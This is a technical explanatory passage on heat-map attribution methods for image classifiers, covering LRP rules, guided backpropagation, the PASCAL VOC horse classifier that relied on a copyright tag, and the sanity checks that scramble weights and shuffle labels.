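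### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus developed, and guided backpropagation also alter the backward pass, but they aren't designed to conserve the score. Both follow the ordinary gradient calculation except at the ReLUs. An ordinary gradient passes through a ReLU if the unit's total was positive in the forward pass. In deconvolution, the backward signal passes through if it is positive, whatever the unit's total was. In guided backpropagation, it passes through only if both the total and the signal are positive.

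Two more units in the small network show the difference. The first, h₃ = ReLU(a₁ − a₂), has a weight of 3 in the score but is inactive because 1 − 2 is negative. The second, h₄ = ReLU(a₂) = 2, has a weight of −1, so it lowers the score from 5 to 3.

| Unit | Total | Backward signal | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | 1 | passes | passes | passes |
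| h₂ | 1 | 2 | passes | passes | passes |
| h₃ | −1 | 3 | stops | passes | stops |
| h₄ | 2 | −1 | passes | stops | stops |
| Result for (a₁, a₂) | | | (5, −1) | (8, −3) | (5, 0) |

Deconvolution discards h₄'s evidence against the class. It also ignores that h₃ was inactive, so the result includes a unit that contributed nothing to the score. Guided backpropagation leaves out h₃ but still discards the evidence from h₄. In a deep network, this filtering happens at every ReLU layer, so a negative signal that the method discards near the top can no longer cancel a positive one further down.

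Samek and Müller describe both methods as ways to find patterns in the image that relate to the output, not to measure how much each pixel contributed to it. Montavon and colleagues likewise note that the pixel values from deconvolution have no defined meaning, except that they should form a pattern a person can interpret.

### The score or its local variation

The developers' main argument for LRP is that it measures how much each pixel contributes to the score, whereas a gradient measures only how sensitive the score is to changes in that pixel. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a photograph of a scooter. The gradient map had high values on the empty street, while the LRP map marked only scooter-like structures.

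They made a longer comparison using the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and breaks many bricks without further help. For their 2019 paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six networks that take the last four frames of the game and predict the future reward for each possible move. They saved 200 versions of each network during training and computed maps for all of them on the same recorded frames. They then measured how much of each map fell on the ball, the paddle and the tunnel, adjusting for the size of each object.

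With LRP, relevance grew first on the ball and then on the paddle. After 40 to 50 of the 200 stages, it also grew on the tunnel, around the time the networks began to dig tunnels. The gradient maps were brighter around the ball than on it and did not respond to the tunnel. Lapuschkin and colleagues explain that the gradient indicates where the ball would have to be to change the prediction most. They conclude that LRP gives the clearer picture and that gradient maps miss the change of strategy.

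This result depended heavily on the choice of rule. Breakout has a black background, which the network receives as 0, so the positive-only rule used in the upper layers would have given it no relevance. In the lowest layer, the researchers therefore used a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the pixel values. A tunnel consists of black pixels where bricks used to be, so without this change LRP would also have missed it almost entirely. But the squared-weight rule can't distinguish empty pixels from bright ones within the 8-by-8 patch that each first-layer unit covers. The comparison shows that this combination of rules tracked the networks' change of strategy better than gradients did, but finding out whether a network relied on the tunnel would require filling it in and checking whether the predictions changed.

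The developers' argument also applies only to the plain gradient. In ReLU networks, the basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input when biases are counted, so any advantage over gradient times input has to come from the other rules.

### How people choose a rule

In their 2015 paper, Bach and colleagues give little guidance on which rule to use, deferring the choice "to the appreciation of the user" or to future work. Samek and colleagues recommended α = 2 and β = 1 in 2016, partly because these values produce "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", and acknowledged that no single rule suits every model. Many users combine rules. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes maps of tissue images made with the ε-rule in the final layer and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers below it.

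If people choose a rule for passing scores back because its maps fall neatly on objects, then another map that falls neatly on an object is weak evidence about the classifier.

Montavon and colleagues agreed that the early choice of rules had been "mainly heuristic" and proposed a theory to justify it, called deep Taylor decomposition. The theory uses a root point for each unit, which is a set of input values at which the unit's output would be about zero. Each input's credit is its change from the root point to its actual value, multiplied by its weight. For ReLU units, they reduce only the inputs that contribute positively until the output reaches zero, which gives the positive-only rule. In the small network, h₂ reaches zero when a₁ falls from 1 to 0.5, so a₁ gets all the credit.

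But h₂ has other root points. It is also zero when both inputs are zero, which leads to the basic rule. And it is zero when a₁ stays at 1 and a₂ rises from 2 to 4, in which case all of h₂'s score goes to a₂ for being below 4. If we keep the original division of h₁'s score, the three root points produce the maps (3, 2), (5, 0) and (1, 4), each of which adds up to 5.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, prove a general version of this objection. They show that the theory can justify any map if the root points may depend on a layer's inputs, and that it is equivalent to gradient times input if the root points are locally constant. They also found that, in a small network, many images had root points outside the region where the calculation is valid. They note that, unlike the Shapley value, deep Taylor decomposition has no set of axioms that uniquely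 determines it.

These results mean the theory is no reason to trust one LRP rule over another, though they do not prove that the maps are wrong. A user therefore needs other evidence that a map matches the classifier's behaviour, such as an edit test.

### Adapting the rules to vision transformers

The original rules suit networks that mostly compute weighted sums with fixed weights. Vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier, cut a picture into square patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In an attention layer, each token collects information from the others as a weighted sum. The network calculates the weights from the picture, so each term in the sum is a product of a weight and a value that both depend on the picture. Transformers also rescale each token by the spread of its own numbers, a step called layer normalisation. Both operations break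 conservation under the original rules.

For a simple example, suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 to give 2, and this output has a relevance of 2. Gradient times input would give 2 to the weight and 2 to the value, so the total would double. Researchers have two main ways to avoid this:

- **Hold the attention weights fixed.** All the relevance goes to the value. Ali and colleagues proposed this in 2022, and they also hold the scale of the layer normalisation fixed.
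- **Divide the relevance between both factors.** AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives 1 to the value and 1 to the weight. As *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes, it then passes the weight's share back to the "queries" and "keys", the quantities from which the network calculated the weight.

The two methods can score the same patch differently. If a patch only causes the network to attend to another patch, holding the attention weights fixed gives the first patch no credit, while AttnLRP can give it some. Transformer users therefore face a choice similar to the one in the small network, and conservation doesn't determine which method to use.

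Both approaches are in current use. *HiLRP* (2026) holds attention fixed, applies the γ-rule to the linear and convolutional layers, and computes the map as gradient times input with a modified backward pass. It also stops with an error if a normalisation layer has no suitable rule. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies the AttnLRP rules to models that process both pictures and text.

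A transformer adds a position code to each token to mark where its patch lies in the image. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) passes relevance back through these codes, which AttnLRP does not do. Its maps of animals such as snakes and sharks covered the whole body, where AttnLRP picked out a few patches. This fuller coverage would be an improvement only if the network relied on the whole body.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) avoids the choice of rule by changing the network. In this design, patches don't exchange information, and the class score is the sum of one contribution per patch plus constants, which the method spreads evenly over the patches. The map therefore adds up to the score, as in LRP, without a separate backward pass. However, the attention weight on each patch still depends on the other patches, so removing a patch may not lower the score by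 exactly that patch's contribution. The design also loses some accuracy and can't explain an existing classifier.

Some of LRP's original developers have since traced scores to visual patterns instead of pixels. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) first rewrite a picture as a sum of patterns from a fixed list, such as edges at particular angles and sizes. They then use the basic rule or the γ-rule to pass relevance one step further, from the pixels to the patterns. The result can show that a classifier's score came from, say, thin vertical edges, whereas a heat map would show only where those edges were in the picture.

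## The horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

In 2016, Lapuschkin and colleagues extended LRP to an older kind of image classifier and compared its maps with those of a deep network. For one photograph of a horse, the network's map highlighted the animal, while the older classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where they found a small copyright tag. They tested the case further in 2019, and it is now the usual example of a Clever Hans predictor.

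### The photographs and the two classifiers

The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 pictures that the organisers of a yearly object recognition competition gathered from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Its labels cover 20 classes of animals, vehicles, household objects and people. A picture can have several labels, so a photograph of someone riding a horse is labelled both "horse" and "person".

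The model that learned the tag was a Fisher vector classifier, though retellings often describe it as a deep network. Fisher vector classifiers were a leading type in the years before deep learning. They summarise thousands of small patches of a picture in one long list of numbers and apply a linear rule to the list. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained 20 of them on the 2007 training pictures, one for each class. Each classifier scores only whether its own class is present, so the horse classifier decided between "horse" and "no horse". Some retellings wrongly suggest that it chose between a horse and a car.

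The other model was a deep network already trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it 20 new outputs and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. They tested both models on the 2007 test pictures, but had trained them on different photographs.

### How the Fisher vector classifier computes a score

The classifier turns a photograph into a horse score in five steps:

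1. It shrinks the picture to at most 480 pixels on its longer side, converts it to grey and covers it with overlapping square patches, from 16 to 40 pixels across. For each patch it computes a descriptor, a list of 128 numbers that record how strongly the brightness changes in different directions. It then compresses each descriptor to 80 numbers. An average picture has about 69,000 descriptors.
2. It compares each descriptor with 256 typical kinds of patch. These come from a mixture model, which describes all the descriptors in the training pictures as 256 overlapping clusters, each with a mean, a spread and a share of the total.
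3. For each cluster, it records how common such patches are in the picture and how they differ from the cluster's mean. This takes 161 numbers per cluster, or 41,216 for all 256. Together they form the Fisher vector.
4. It does this for the whole picture, for the top, middle and bottom strips, and for the four quadrants, and joins the eight results into a list of about 330,000 numbers.
5. It rescales the list, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the products and a constant.

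The third step is the least familiar. For one of the 80 numbers in a descriptor, *l*, and a cluster with share π, mean μ and spread σ, the descriptor contributes

m(l) = (γ / √π) × (l − μ) / σ

where γ is the degree to which the descriptor belongs to the cluster, from 0 to 1. Suppose the cluster has a share of 0.25, a mean of 10 and a spread of 2, and three descriptors belong to it fully. If their values are 14, 11 and 8, they contribute 4, 1 and −2. The classifier averages such contributions, so the Fisher vector does not record which patch each one came from. Only the strips and quadrants preserve some information about position.

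### Two nearly equal scores

The competition measured classifiers by average precision. To compute it for horses, one sorts the test pictures from highest to lowest horse score and, at each horse, calculates what share of the pictures up to and including that one show horses. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If a collection has three horses, ranked 1st, 2nd and 5th, the shares are 100%, 100% and 60%, and the average precision is 87%. The 2007 competition used a slightly coarser version of this average.

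The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45% on horses and the deep network 81.60%, which gave little reason to prefer either for finding horses. The near tie was unusual, because the network was well ahead on average across all 20 classes. Lapuschkin and colleagues gave the Fisher vector classifier's mean as 55.99% in 2016, but the scores in their table average 59.99%, the figure they printed in 2019, so the earlier number is probably a misprint. The network's scores in that table average 71.76%, slightly below the 72.12% given in both papers.

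Comparing the two models' scores would have drawn attention to classes other than horses. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues plotted the scores against each other, class by class. Birds, dogs and sheep stood out because the network scored much higher on them than the Fisher vector classifier did. The two models performed about equally well on horses, boats and aeroplanes, the classes for which the Fisher vector classifier relied most on something other than the object.

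### Carrying relevance back to the pixels

To draw a heat map for the Fisher vector classifier, LRP has to undo the averaging. It starts with the linear rule, which gives each number in the long list a relevance equal to its value times its weight, plus an equal share of the constant.

Next, the method divides each number's relevance among the descriptors in proportion to their contributions. If the number in the example above has a relevance of 0.6, the three descriptors with contributions of 4, 1 and −2 receive 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the ε-rule for this step, so the values in the map do not add up exactly to the score.

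Finally, the method divides each descriptor's relevance evenly among the pixels of its patch. In a 16-by-16 patch, each pixel gets 1/256 of the relevance, whether it belongs to a letter or to the grass behind the letter. A pixel's value on the map is the sum of its shares from all the patches that cover it. Maps of this classifier are therefore much coarser than those of the deep network, and can show that a corner matters but not which marks there do.

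In 2016, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested whether these maps were related to the classifier's behaviour. They replaced descriptors with random ones drawn from the mixture model, and the class score fell faster when they replaced the most relevant descriptors first than when they replaced them in random order. Random order is a weak baseline, but the result makes it unlikely that the maps were arbitrary.

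### The heat map, the tag and the edits

On the first horse photograph, almost all the relevance was in the lower left corner, where the tag was. One map could be a fluke, so the researchers also averaged the maps for a random sample of horse pictures. The corner was bright on that average map too, whereas the deep network's average map was brightest around the middle, where the animals usually are.

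An average map shows that a pattern recurs, but not how often. If 20 of 100 maps have a value of 5 in the corner and the rest have 0, the average is 1, the same as if all 100 had a value of 1. Finding the frequency required looking at the pictures. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported similar tags at the bottom or lower left of about 20% of the horse pictures, in both the training and the test set. The tagged pictures came from a single horse-themed picture archive. Apparently nobody had noticed the tags, although the benchmark had been in wide use for almost a decade.

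So about four in five horse pictures had no tag, which retellings tend to leave out. The tag can't explain most of the classifier's score. Suppose one picture in twenty shows a horse and a fifth of the horses have a tag. A classifier that put the tagged horses first and all other pictures in random order would have an average precision of about 27%. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45%, so it must have recognised many untagged horses in other ways. The researchers later grouped its maps by similarity and found that it also used horses with riders, and the wooden hurdles at show-jumping events. The 2019 paper describes the model as "relying mainly" on the tag, which is plausible for the tagged pictures but not for the class as a whole.

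The researchers then removed the tag from horse photographs and ran the classifiers again. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, with and without the tag. The table gives the results they reported.

| Picture | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| First horse, with tag | Horse | Horse |
| First horse, tag removed | No horse | Horse |
| Second horse, with tag | Horse | No result given |
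| Second horse, tag removed | No horse | No result given |
| Sports car on a meadow, no tag | No horse | No result given |
| Sports car on a meadow, with tag | Horse | No result given |

The tag was removed from two horse photographs and added to one artificial picture. The deep network was tested on one photograph, and removing the tag did not noticeably change its prediction or heat map. In the Fisher vector map for the same photograph, removing the tag eliminated the relevance in the corner and left the rest of the map unchanged.

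The heat map showed that LRP credited most of the score to the corner, which led people to inspect a part of the picture they would otherwise have ignored. This was useful because they had to notice the tag before they could test the effect of removing it. But the credit a region gets can differ from how much the classifier relies on it, as with the hull-or-water classifier. The map alone couldn't rule out that the horse was enough for a correct answer without the tag. Removing the tag from these two photographs showed that it wasn't.

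The sports car test addresses a possible objection to the removals, that retouching can lower a score by damaging the picture in some unrelated way, such as leaving a smooth patch where there was texture. Such damage would hardly make the classifier label a car as a horse. The test also shows that the tag can be enough for a horse label without any horse in the picture, at least on a meadow. Grass is a common background for horses and may have brought the score close to the threshold, although the score didn't cross it without the tag. A tagged car on a road would have been a harder test.

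The idea that the classifier confused horses with cars also comes from the sports car picture. The main text of the 2019 paper describes the prediction as changing "from 'car' to 'horse'". According to the more exact description in the appendix, the horse classifier detected no horse in the picture without the tag and detected one with the tag. The car classifier computes a separate score, so it could have detected a car in both versions.

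### Tagged and untagged horses

Three edited pictures can't show how much the tag mattered across the test set, but the appendix of the 2019 paper has some evidence. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the horse test pictures into those with a tag and those without, and measured each classifier's recall (the share of horses it finds) for both groups. The Fisher vector classifier's recall was considerably higher for the tagged pictures, while the deep network's was about the same for both groups.

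This comparison covers far more pictures than the edits, but nobody changed the pictures, so the groups may differ in more than the tag. Photographs from a horse archive probably show the animal large and in clear view, which would make them easier for any classifier. The deep network's results count against this explanation, because easier pictures would presumably have been easier for it too. Together, the comparison and the edits are good evidence that the tag affected many of the predictions for tagged horses. The most direct test would be to erase every tag in the test set and recompute the average precision, but neither paper reports doing this.

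In the same comparison, both models seemed to do better on pictures with a hurdle. Grouping pictures this way can mislead, because those with hurdles often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, which makes its outline tall and narrow. The Fisher vector maps marked the hurdles, while the network's maps marked the horse and the rider's knees. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded from the maps alone that the network did not use the hurdles. That is a reasonable reading, but erasing the hurdles from a few of these pictures would have tested it in the same way as the tag.

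### Why this classifier learned the tag

One of several reasons Lapuschkin and colleagues give is that the classifier divides the picture into strips and quadrants. The lower left quadrant has its own block of numbers in the long list, with its own weights. Training can therefore give a large weight to letter-like patches in that quadrant and none to letters elsewhere, such as on a shop sign in the middle of a street scene. The division usually improves this kind of classifier because it preserves some of the layout of a scene, but it also makes a cue with a fixed position easy to learn.

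Another reason is that the training set was small and not very varied. A tag looks nearly the same each time, while horses differ in colour, pose, size and position. With few examples, the tag is a simple and very reliable sign of a horse in the pictures that have it. The deep network, by contrast, was trained on more than a million ImageNet pictures before it was trained on PASCAL VOC. Two of the ImageNet classes, "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse) and "zebra", are close to "horse", so the network already had features that responded to the shape of such animals.

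In 2016, Lapuschkin and colleagues also partly credited the network's depth and its training on many classes at once, which they thought favoured natural image features over simpler ones such as copyright text.

These reasons are all plausible, but the two papers don't test them separately. To test the first, one could train the Fisher vector classifier without strips and quadrants and see whether it still responded to the tag. Comparing it with the deep network can't show which reasons are right, because the models differed in many other ways. The network was fine-tuned on pictures from the 2012 edition, while the count of tagged horses is for the 2007 collection, so the network may have had less opportunity to learn the tag. It also worked with smaller pictures, because the software reduced each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and, for the heat maps, kept only the central 227.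 This crop removes almost 6% of the width from each side of a landscape picture, possibly including some of the tag's letters.

### Boats, water and the use of context

The Fisher vector classifier for boats similarly relied on the water around them. Its maps gave positive relevance to the water in the lower part of the picture and often negative relevance to the boats, because they covered the water. In one photograph, a person blocking the water also received strongly negative relevance, although almost a third of the boat pictures include people. The deep network's maps followed the outlines of the boats and sails.

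For a picture of a shipwreck on land, the Fisher vector map showed strong evidence against "boat", and the model predicted "aeroplane" instead. The network's map still gave the wreck's outline positive relevance. The picture works like an edit test because it shows a boat without water, but no editing was needed. However, it is only one picture, and a wreck may differ from other boats in more than its location.

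To measure such habits for whole classes, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced the outside-inside relevance ratio. PASCAL VOC includes a box around each labelled object, so one can compare the average positive relevance per pixel outside and inside the boxes:

μ = (average relevance outside) / (average relevance inside)

If the total relevance is 400 across 2,000 pixels outside the box and 250 across 500 pixels inside it, the averages are 0.2 and 0.5, and the ratio is 0.4. More than 60% of the relevance in this example is outside the box, so a low ratio doesn't mean that most of the relevance is on the object.

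| Class | Fisher vector: average precision | Fisher vector: ratio | Deep network: average precision | Deep network: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 70.88% | 1.08 | 77.20% | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 0.70 | 88.08% | 0.09 |
| Chair | 51.92% | 0.55 | 51.04% | 0.68 |
| Horse | 80.45% | 0.40 | 81.60% | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 0.25 | 74.04% | 0.13 |

The ratio clearly picks out boats and aeroplanes, for which the Fisher vector classifier used the sky. But it would not have exposed the copyright tag. The horse ratio of 0.40 is only the eighth highest of the 20 classes for that classifier, behind birds, sofas and potted plants. A tag covers few pixels and appears in a fifth of the pictures, so it has little effect on the class average. The researchers found the tag by looking at individual maps.

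A low ratio doesn't guarantee that a classifier performs well either. For sheep, the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the animals themselves, but it responded to the texture of their wool and not to their shape, and its average precision was under 50%.

Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context, but their ratios don't fully support this. The network had the higher ratio in 8 of the 20 classes, including chairs, sofas and dining tables, which often appear in the same room. Small differences between the models also mean little, because the researchers used different LRP rules for them. The Fisher vector maps spread relevance evenly over patches, so some of it falls outside the box even when the patch contains part of the object.

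### A deep network trained on the 2007 pictures

Later work suggests that depth alone does not protect a model from relying on the tag. In *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), Bykov, Müller and colleagues trained VGG16, a larger deep network, on PASCAL VOC 2007 itself. It reached 91.6% accuracy on the test pictures, which is not directly comparable with average precision. On an LRP map for "horse", the tag in the lower left corner had positive relevance.

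Bykov and colleagues wanted to measure how certain such a map is. They switched off random units in the network, computed a map, and repeated this many times with different units. For each pixel, they then took the 5th percentile of its relevance values. If a pixel is positive on the resulting map, its relevance was positive in about 95% of the versions. The tag was positive on this map, and they concluded that the Clever Hans effect was present "with high certainty".

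The certainty refers to how closely the maps from slightly different versions of one network agree. If LRP tended to assign too much relevance to sharp, high-contrast letters, it would do so in nearly every version, and the 5th percentile would still be positive. The colours don't show how much the tag mattered either, because the software scaled each map to its own highest value.

Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) present the experiment again in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, with two horse photographs. They write in the text that the tag had high relevance in both, but in the caption they mention the tag for one photograph and the rider for the other.

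The maps are a good reason to suspect that a deep network can learn the tag when it trains on the 2007 pictures, which would point to the training data as a large part of the explanation. But neither paper reports an edit test, so the evidence for VGG16 is still at the stage the Fisher vector case was at before anyone removed the tag. Someone would still have to erase the tag and see whether VGG16 missed the horse.

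## Checking that a map depends on the model and not only on the picture

The copyright tag in VGG16's maps might be bright only because LRP highlights sharp letters. Even a map that looks right, such as one that traces the outline of a horse, may not show that the classifier recognised the animal, because a method that traces every outline in a picture would produce the same map.

An edge detector marks the places where brightness changes sharply, and it needs neither a classifier nor training data. The Laplace filter, for example, adds up the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. In an even area where every pixel is 5, the result is 20 − 20 = 0. If one neighbour is 1 instead, the result is 16 − 20 = −4, so the pixel shows up as part of an edge. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the output of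 an edge detector with heat maps of a large network and found that some of the maps looked very much like it. They warned that people who see an object's edges in a map can easily mistake them for the reason behind the classification.

### Scrambling the weights and shuffling the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks, based on the idea that a map can't explain a model if it stays the same when the model changes completely. The first check destroys what a network has learned, layer by layer:

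1. Compute the map of a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which computes the class scores, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, leave the layers above it random, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports this check on Inception v3, a large ImageNet network scrambled in 17 blocks, and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Scrambling single layers while the rest of the network kept its trained weights gave similar results.

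"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares two maps using rank correlation, which measures how similarly they rank the pixels. It computes this once with signed attributions and once with absolute values. For Inception v3, it adds structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. All these measures are near 0 when one of the maps is random noise.

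Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps passed because they changed with the weights. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. In one example, a network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with random weights, so a doctor could not have told from the map whether the network had learned anything.

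The results for gradient times input and integrated gradients depended on whether the maps kept their signs. With signs, the rank correlation with the original map dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. With absolute values, it stayed much higher, and the shape of a bird remained visible even after several blocks had been randomized. To see how this can happen, suppose a picture has two black pixels with the value 0 and two white ones with the value 8. If the gradients are (3, −2, 2, 1), gradient times input gives (0, 0, 16, 8). With random gradients of (−1, 2, −3, 2), it gives (0, 0, −24, 16). One sign has flipped, but both maps are blank on the black pixels and strong on the white ones, so a map of absolute values shows the white shape both times.

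The second check changes the training data. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7, and trained a network until it got more than 95% of these labels right. It could do this only by memorising the pictures, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive values to most of the digit. In the gradient times input and integrated gradients maps, the signs changed but the digit was still easy to see. Someone who judged these maps by eye could have accepted them as explanations from a working classifier.

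Even a gradient map, which passes both checks, can show edges that have nothing to do with learning. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a very simple network that applies one random filter at every position, passes each result through a ReLU and adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nearby units are active. In a one-dimensional example, the filter multiplies a pixel's left neighbour by −2, the pixel by 1 and its right neighbour by 2, then adds the results. The input is a row of pixels with the values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, and further 1s on both sides. Every unit is active except the two at the step from 5 down to 1, where the filter gives −3 and −7. The gradient is therefore 1 everywhere except at the four pixels around that step, where it is 3, 2, −2 and −1, so the map shows an edge even though the filter was never trained. Adebayo and colleagues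 suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at every ReLU during the backward pass. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), Nie, Zhang and Patel proved that this approximately reproduces the input picture in a random network with one layer of many filters.

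A patch of two pixels with the values 1 and 0 shows why. Suppose the layer has eight filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), each appearing twice, once with a weight of +1 in the class score and once with −1. Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) give a positive total for this patch, so four filters are active. The ordinary gradient adds up these four filters multiplied by their weights, and they cancel to (0, 0). Guided backpropagation drops the two with negative weights, which leaves (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), the patch itself at twice the brightness. For another class with the opposite weights, the result would also be (2, 0).

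In a larger random network, the gradient does not cancel exactly and leaves noise, while guided backpropagation still adds up filters that resemble the picture. Guided backpropagation reproduces the picture well in convolutional networks because each filter covers only a small patch, so a moderate number of filters can match any patch. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, 64 such filters reproduced a photograph of a cat better than 70,000 units that each covered the whole of a smaller version of the photograph.

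Deconvolution ignores whether a unit was active, so it produces noise in the same random network. But if the network includes max-pooling, which passes on only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, deconvolution also redraws the picture. The strongest responses nearly always come from active units, so max-pooling restores the missing information about which units were active.

The map from a trained network reproduces only part of the picture. The network's first filters respond mainly to edges, and the later convolutional layers remove further patterns, so smooth backgrounds disappear and the outlines of objects remain. Nie and colleagues loaded VGG16's trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the rest random. They found that the convolutional layers determined what disappeared from the map. It made almost no difference whether the last few layers, which combine the remaining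 patterns into class scores, were trained or random.

They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby (a tall fur hat). The gradient map changed greatly, but the maps from guided backpropagation and deconvolution hardly changed. In 10,000 other images, the gradient maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far more than the guided backpropagation maps did. A guided backpropagation map can therefore suggest which details get past the convolutional layers, but not which class they support.

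The positive-only LRP rule loses information about the class for a different reason, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced to repeated averaging. If each unit in a stack of two-unit layers passes 75% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 25% to that unit's neighbour, relevance of (1, 0) at the top becomes (0.75, 0.25) one layer down and (0.625, 0.375) after two. After ten layers it is about (0.5005, 0.4995), while relevance that started as (0, 1) is about (0.4995, 0.5005), so the two maps are practically the same. Sixt and colleagues proved that long chains of such non-negative steps generally have this effect. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, VGG16's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

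Sixt and colleagues found that the αβ-rule of layer-wise relevance propagation still loses information from the upper layers at α = 2 and β = 1, the most common setting, which includes some negative relevance. Sufficiently large values of α and β prevented the loss but gave rather noisy maps. The basic rule keeps the information because it matches gradient times input. Of the methods they tested that change the backward pass, only DeepLIFT kept it. DeepLIFT passes back differences from a baseline and lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When the researchers removed this interaction, DeepLIFT lost the information too.

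This proof concerns deep networks. The Fisher vector classifier does not have many successive layers, so the proof gives no reason to doubt its maps.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extended the result about random networks to several methods, including the positive-only LRP rule. They propose a more favourable reading, in which the maps represent the information a network takes from a picture rather than a score for each pixel. That information would still be useful, but most users expect much more from a map titled "horse".

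### Objections to the scrambling check

A method can also fail the check because the pictures are too simple. In the standard collection of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the picture. A correct map of a trained network should highlight it, and a map of a random network may do the same because there is nothing else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks for which the trained network should look at only part of the picture:

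- **Cut digits.** Half of the pictures lose their bottom half, and the network has to recognise which ones.
- **Digits with shapes.** A picture contains a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network names the digit and another names the added shape, each with 99% accuracy.
- **Pairs of photographs.** A picture combines two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always comes from the first group of classes, to which the espresso belongs. The network reached an accuracy of about 77%.

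In each task, guided backpropagation produced visibly different maps for the trained and random networks. For the pair with the baboon, the trained network's map marked only the espresso, while the random network's map covered both photographs.

These results are example pictures with no measure of similarity, but they are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They also fit the earlier explanation, because convolutional layers that learned to ignore baboons would leave only the espresso to redraw. They don't show that the method can separate two classes that the same network recognises. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes that a failed check is evidence about a particular combination of method, network and task. Yona and Greenfeld write that the check may be too weak to help people choose a method, because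 both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed it on their tasks.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, who include several of LRP's developers, object to using the check to rank methods. They point out that a method could get an excellent score by drawing new random noise each time, without using the network, because two unrelated maps have a structural similarity near 0. Gradient maps are noisy, so some of their good score may come from the noise.

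Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should sometimes change little when a model is scrambled from the top, because the lower layers stay intact. If those layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't use it, whether they are trained or random, so an accurate map will leave the lake dark in both cases. When Binder and colleagues kept the lower part of VGG16 and scrambled the rest, the LRP maps still marked the outlines of a fish and a golf ball, but not the lake or the grass.

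Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to keep their influence when the layers above are scrambled. Suppose a unit with random weights receives ten strong inputs and ten weak ones, and the strong ones are ten times as large. According to a theorem in the same paper, if the strong inputs contribute positively, the weak ones have only about a 3% chance of contributing more. Binder and colleagues also scrambled a single layer in a network with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past that layer. The class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, so there was little change for a map to show.

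These are good reasons for maps to stay partly similar when a network is partly scrambled. They defend guided backpropagation less convincingly, because its maps hardly changed even when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled every layer. Binder and colleagues accept the check as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map at all. But when they blurred the highlighted regions and recorded the fall in the network's output, guided backpropagation and several LRP rules did better than gradient-based methods, although the scrambling test would have ranked the gradient-based methods higher.

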